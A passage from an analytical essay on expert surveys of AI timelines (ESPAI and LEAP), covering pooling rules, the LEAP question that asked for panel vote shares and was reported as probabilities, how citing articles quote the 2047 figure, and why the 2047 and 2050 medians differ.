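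With medians of 80% and 50%, the median unconditional chance can be anywhere from close to zero up to 50%. It can't be higher because at least half the experts give 50% or less even when they assume agreement. It is exactly 40% if the experts fall in the same order on both questions, so that those who think agreement more likely also expect it sooner. It is plausible that the answers tend that way, so 40% may be a reasonable guess, but checking it requires the individual answers.

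Taking the median of the conditional dates also gives every expert the same weight. An expert who sees a 5% chance of agreement before 2100 counts as much towards the 2050 figure as one who is certain of it. Under a linear pool, the unconditional curve would be the average of cᵢ · Fᵢ(t), where cᵢ is the probability expert i gives to agreement before 2100 and Fᵢ is that expert's conditional curve. Dividing by the average cᵢ gives the pool's conditional curve, in which the first expert's dates have a twentieth of the weight of the second's.

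### Forecasting a vote instead of an event

The institute asks about panelists' agreement so that it can score the forecasts later. An earlier LEAP question of this kind led to a dispute in 2025. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario for AI progress. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert gave 28% to a "slow" scenario and the rest to a "moderate" one. Murphy and colleagues used averages because medians might not sum to 100%.

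However, the survey asked respondents to forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. An expert who considers rapid progress impossible but expects a quarter of the panel to choose it should answer 25%.

A pseudonymous forum writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far the answers can diverge. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then

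0.23 · 0.9 + 0.77 · 0.2 = 36%

To forecast the vote share, she also needs to guess how many panelists will choose "rapid" in each case. If she expects 49 out of 57 when progress is rapid and 11 when it isn't, her average is about 20 people, or 35% of the panel. (The post has 13 instead of 11 in one place, but its result follows only from 11.) This average is her best forecast if the institute scores by squared error, as titotal reports. If it used absolute error, her best forecast would be about 20%, the share in the more likely case.

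The same reasoning works in reverse. If s is the expected share of votes for "rapid", and a and b are the shares expected with and without rapid progress, the underlying probability is

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

With s = 23% and the shares in the example, p is about 6%. If the panel were sure to be unanimous and correct, p would be 23%. The reported number could therefore reflect quite different beliefs about AI.

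Some panelists may also have misread the question. The scenarios filled most of three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. As titotal notes, one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The 23% may therefore mix vote shares with ordinary probabilities, and no formula can separate the two afterwards.

After this criticism, the institute's team corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The team defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but a vote can be scored. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still make a useful forecast of how his colleagues will vote. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings.

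These are good reasons to include a question about votes, but they don't support calling the answer a probability of rapid progress. titotal agrees that the rest of the report stands and recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario alongside questions that can be scored.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress than that had to count that outcome as "slow", so the 28% includes forecasts of much slower progress than the scenario describes.

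The 2026 AGI question avoids the main error because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. But the answer still depends on when the panel agrees, not only on when AGI arrives. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050.

### How others cite the figures, and better wording

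Most readers see survey results in someone else's article, where the author has already chosen a number. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 ESPAI paper. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. If those six authors had chosen between the milestones by coin toss, the chance of all six picking HLMI would have been 1 in 64. The sample is too small to measure the preference precisely and doesn't cover newspapers, but it suggests that the HLMI year, 2047, usually appears without the FAOL year, 2116.

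Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year. For his merged sample of HLMI and FAOL answers, he suggests writing that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. His full version adds the range of probabilities for the middle half of experts at each date, which is 1% to 60% for 2048.

This is more informative than a median year because readers learn how gradually the probability rises and how far experts disagree. But, as he acknowledges, the survey didn't ask about 2048 or 2103. Respondents who gave probabilities for HLMI gave them for 2033, 2043 and 2063. If someone gave the median answers of 30% for 2043 and 50% for 2063, their probability for 2048 must be between those figures, whichever curve the analysts fit, but their probability for 2103 could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The wording for 2048 therefore stays fairly close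 to what people said, while the wording for 2103 depends partly on the fitted curves. He allows rounding the dates to 2050 and 2100, which would make them look less exact.

The phrase "the median expert thinks" also doesn't specify the pooling rule, the choice of which moves the 20% date by about 11 years. Writers who use it could say that the figures come from the median of the fitted curves and combine two questions.

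For an even shorter summary, Adamczewski suggests saying that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. His curve does put 60% of its probability between those dates, but this summary leaves out the 20% chance of an earlier date, which may matter most to someone planning for the next two decades.

### Comparing 2047 with 2050

The median years from ESPAI in 2023 and LEAP in 2026 are only three years apart, which looks like agreement. The details are quite different:

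| | ESPAI | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Published year | 2047 | 2050 |
| Event | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Most panelists agree that AGI, as defined for non-physical work, exists |
| Condition | No major disruption to science | The panel agrees before 2100 |
| Respondents | 1,714 authors from six AI venues | A panel of experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy |
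| Survey date | October 2023 | April–May 2026 |
| Pooling rule | 50% date of the average curve | Median of individual median dates |

The difference in pooling rules is the easiest to remove, because half of the ESPAI sample directly gave the date by which they saw a 50% chance of the milestone. The median of those dates was 2043, which widens the gap from three years to seven.

Removing the 2100 condition widens the gap between the ESPAI and LEAP medians further. An ESPAI respondent who gave the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90% probability has almost all of her probability before 2100, so conditioning on arrival by then would move her median by less than a year. The LEAP forecaster with an 80% chance of agreement has an unconditional median of about 2057, which makes the gap about 14 years. ESPAI's assumption about science explains some of the gap, but nobody has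 measured how much.

The definitions should move the dates in the opposite direction. Under LEAP's milestone, which excludes physical work, the system can fall short on 10% of tasks and cost five times as much as a person. The milestone also requires a commercial product and agreement from a majority of the panel, but overall it looks considerably easier than HLMI, so the same group of people should give it an earlier date.

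LEAP's respondents had also seen two and a half more years of AI progress. ESPAI's median year for HLMI fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The median expert in LEAP predicted that, by the end of 2026, the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

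The remaining likely sources of the gap are the choice of respondents and the need for a majority of the panel to agree. The mix of professions is probably not the main reason. In the 2025 surveys, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, although those surveys did not include the AGI question.
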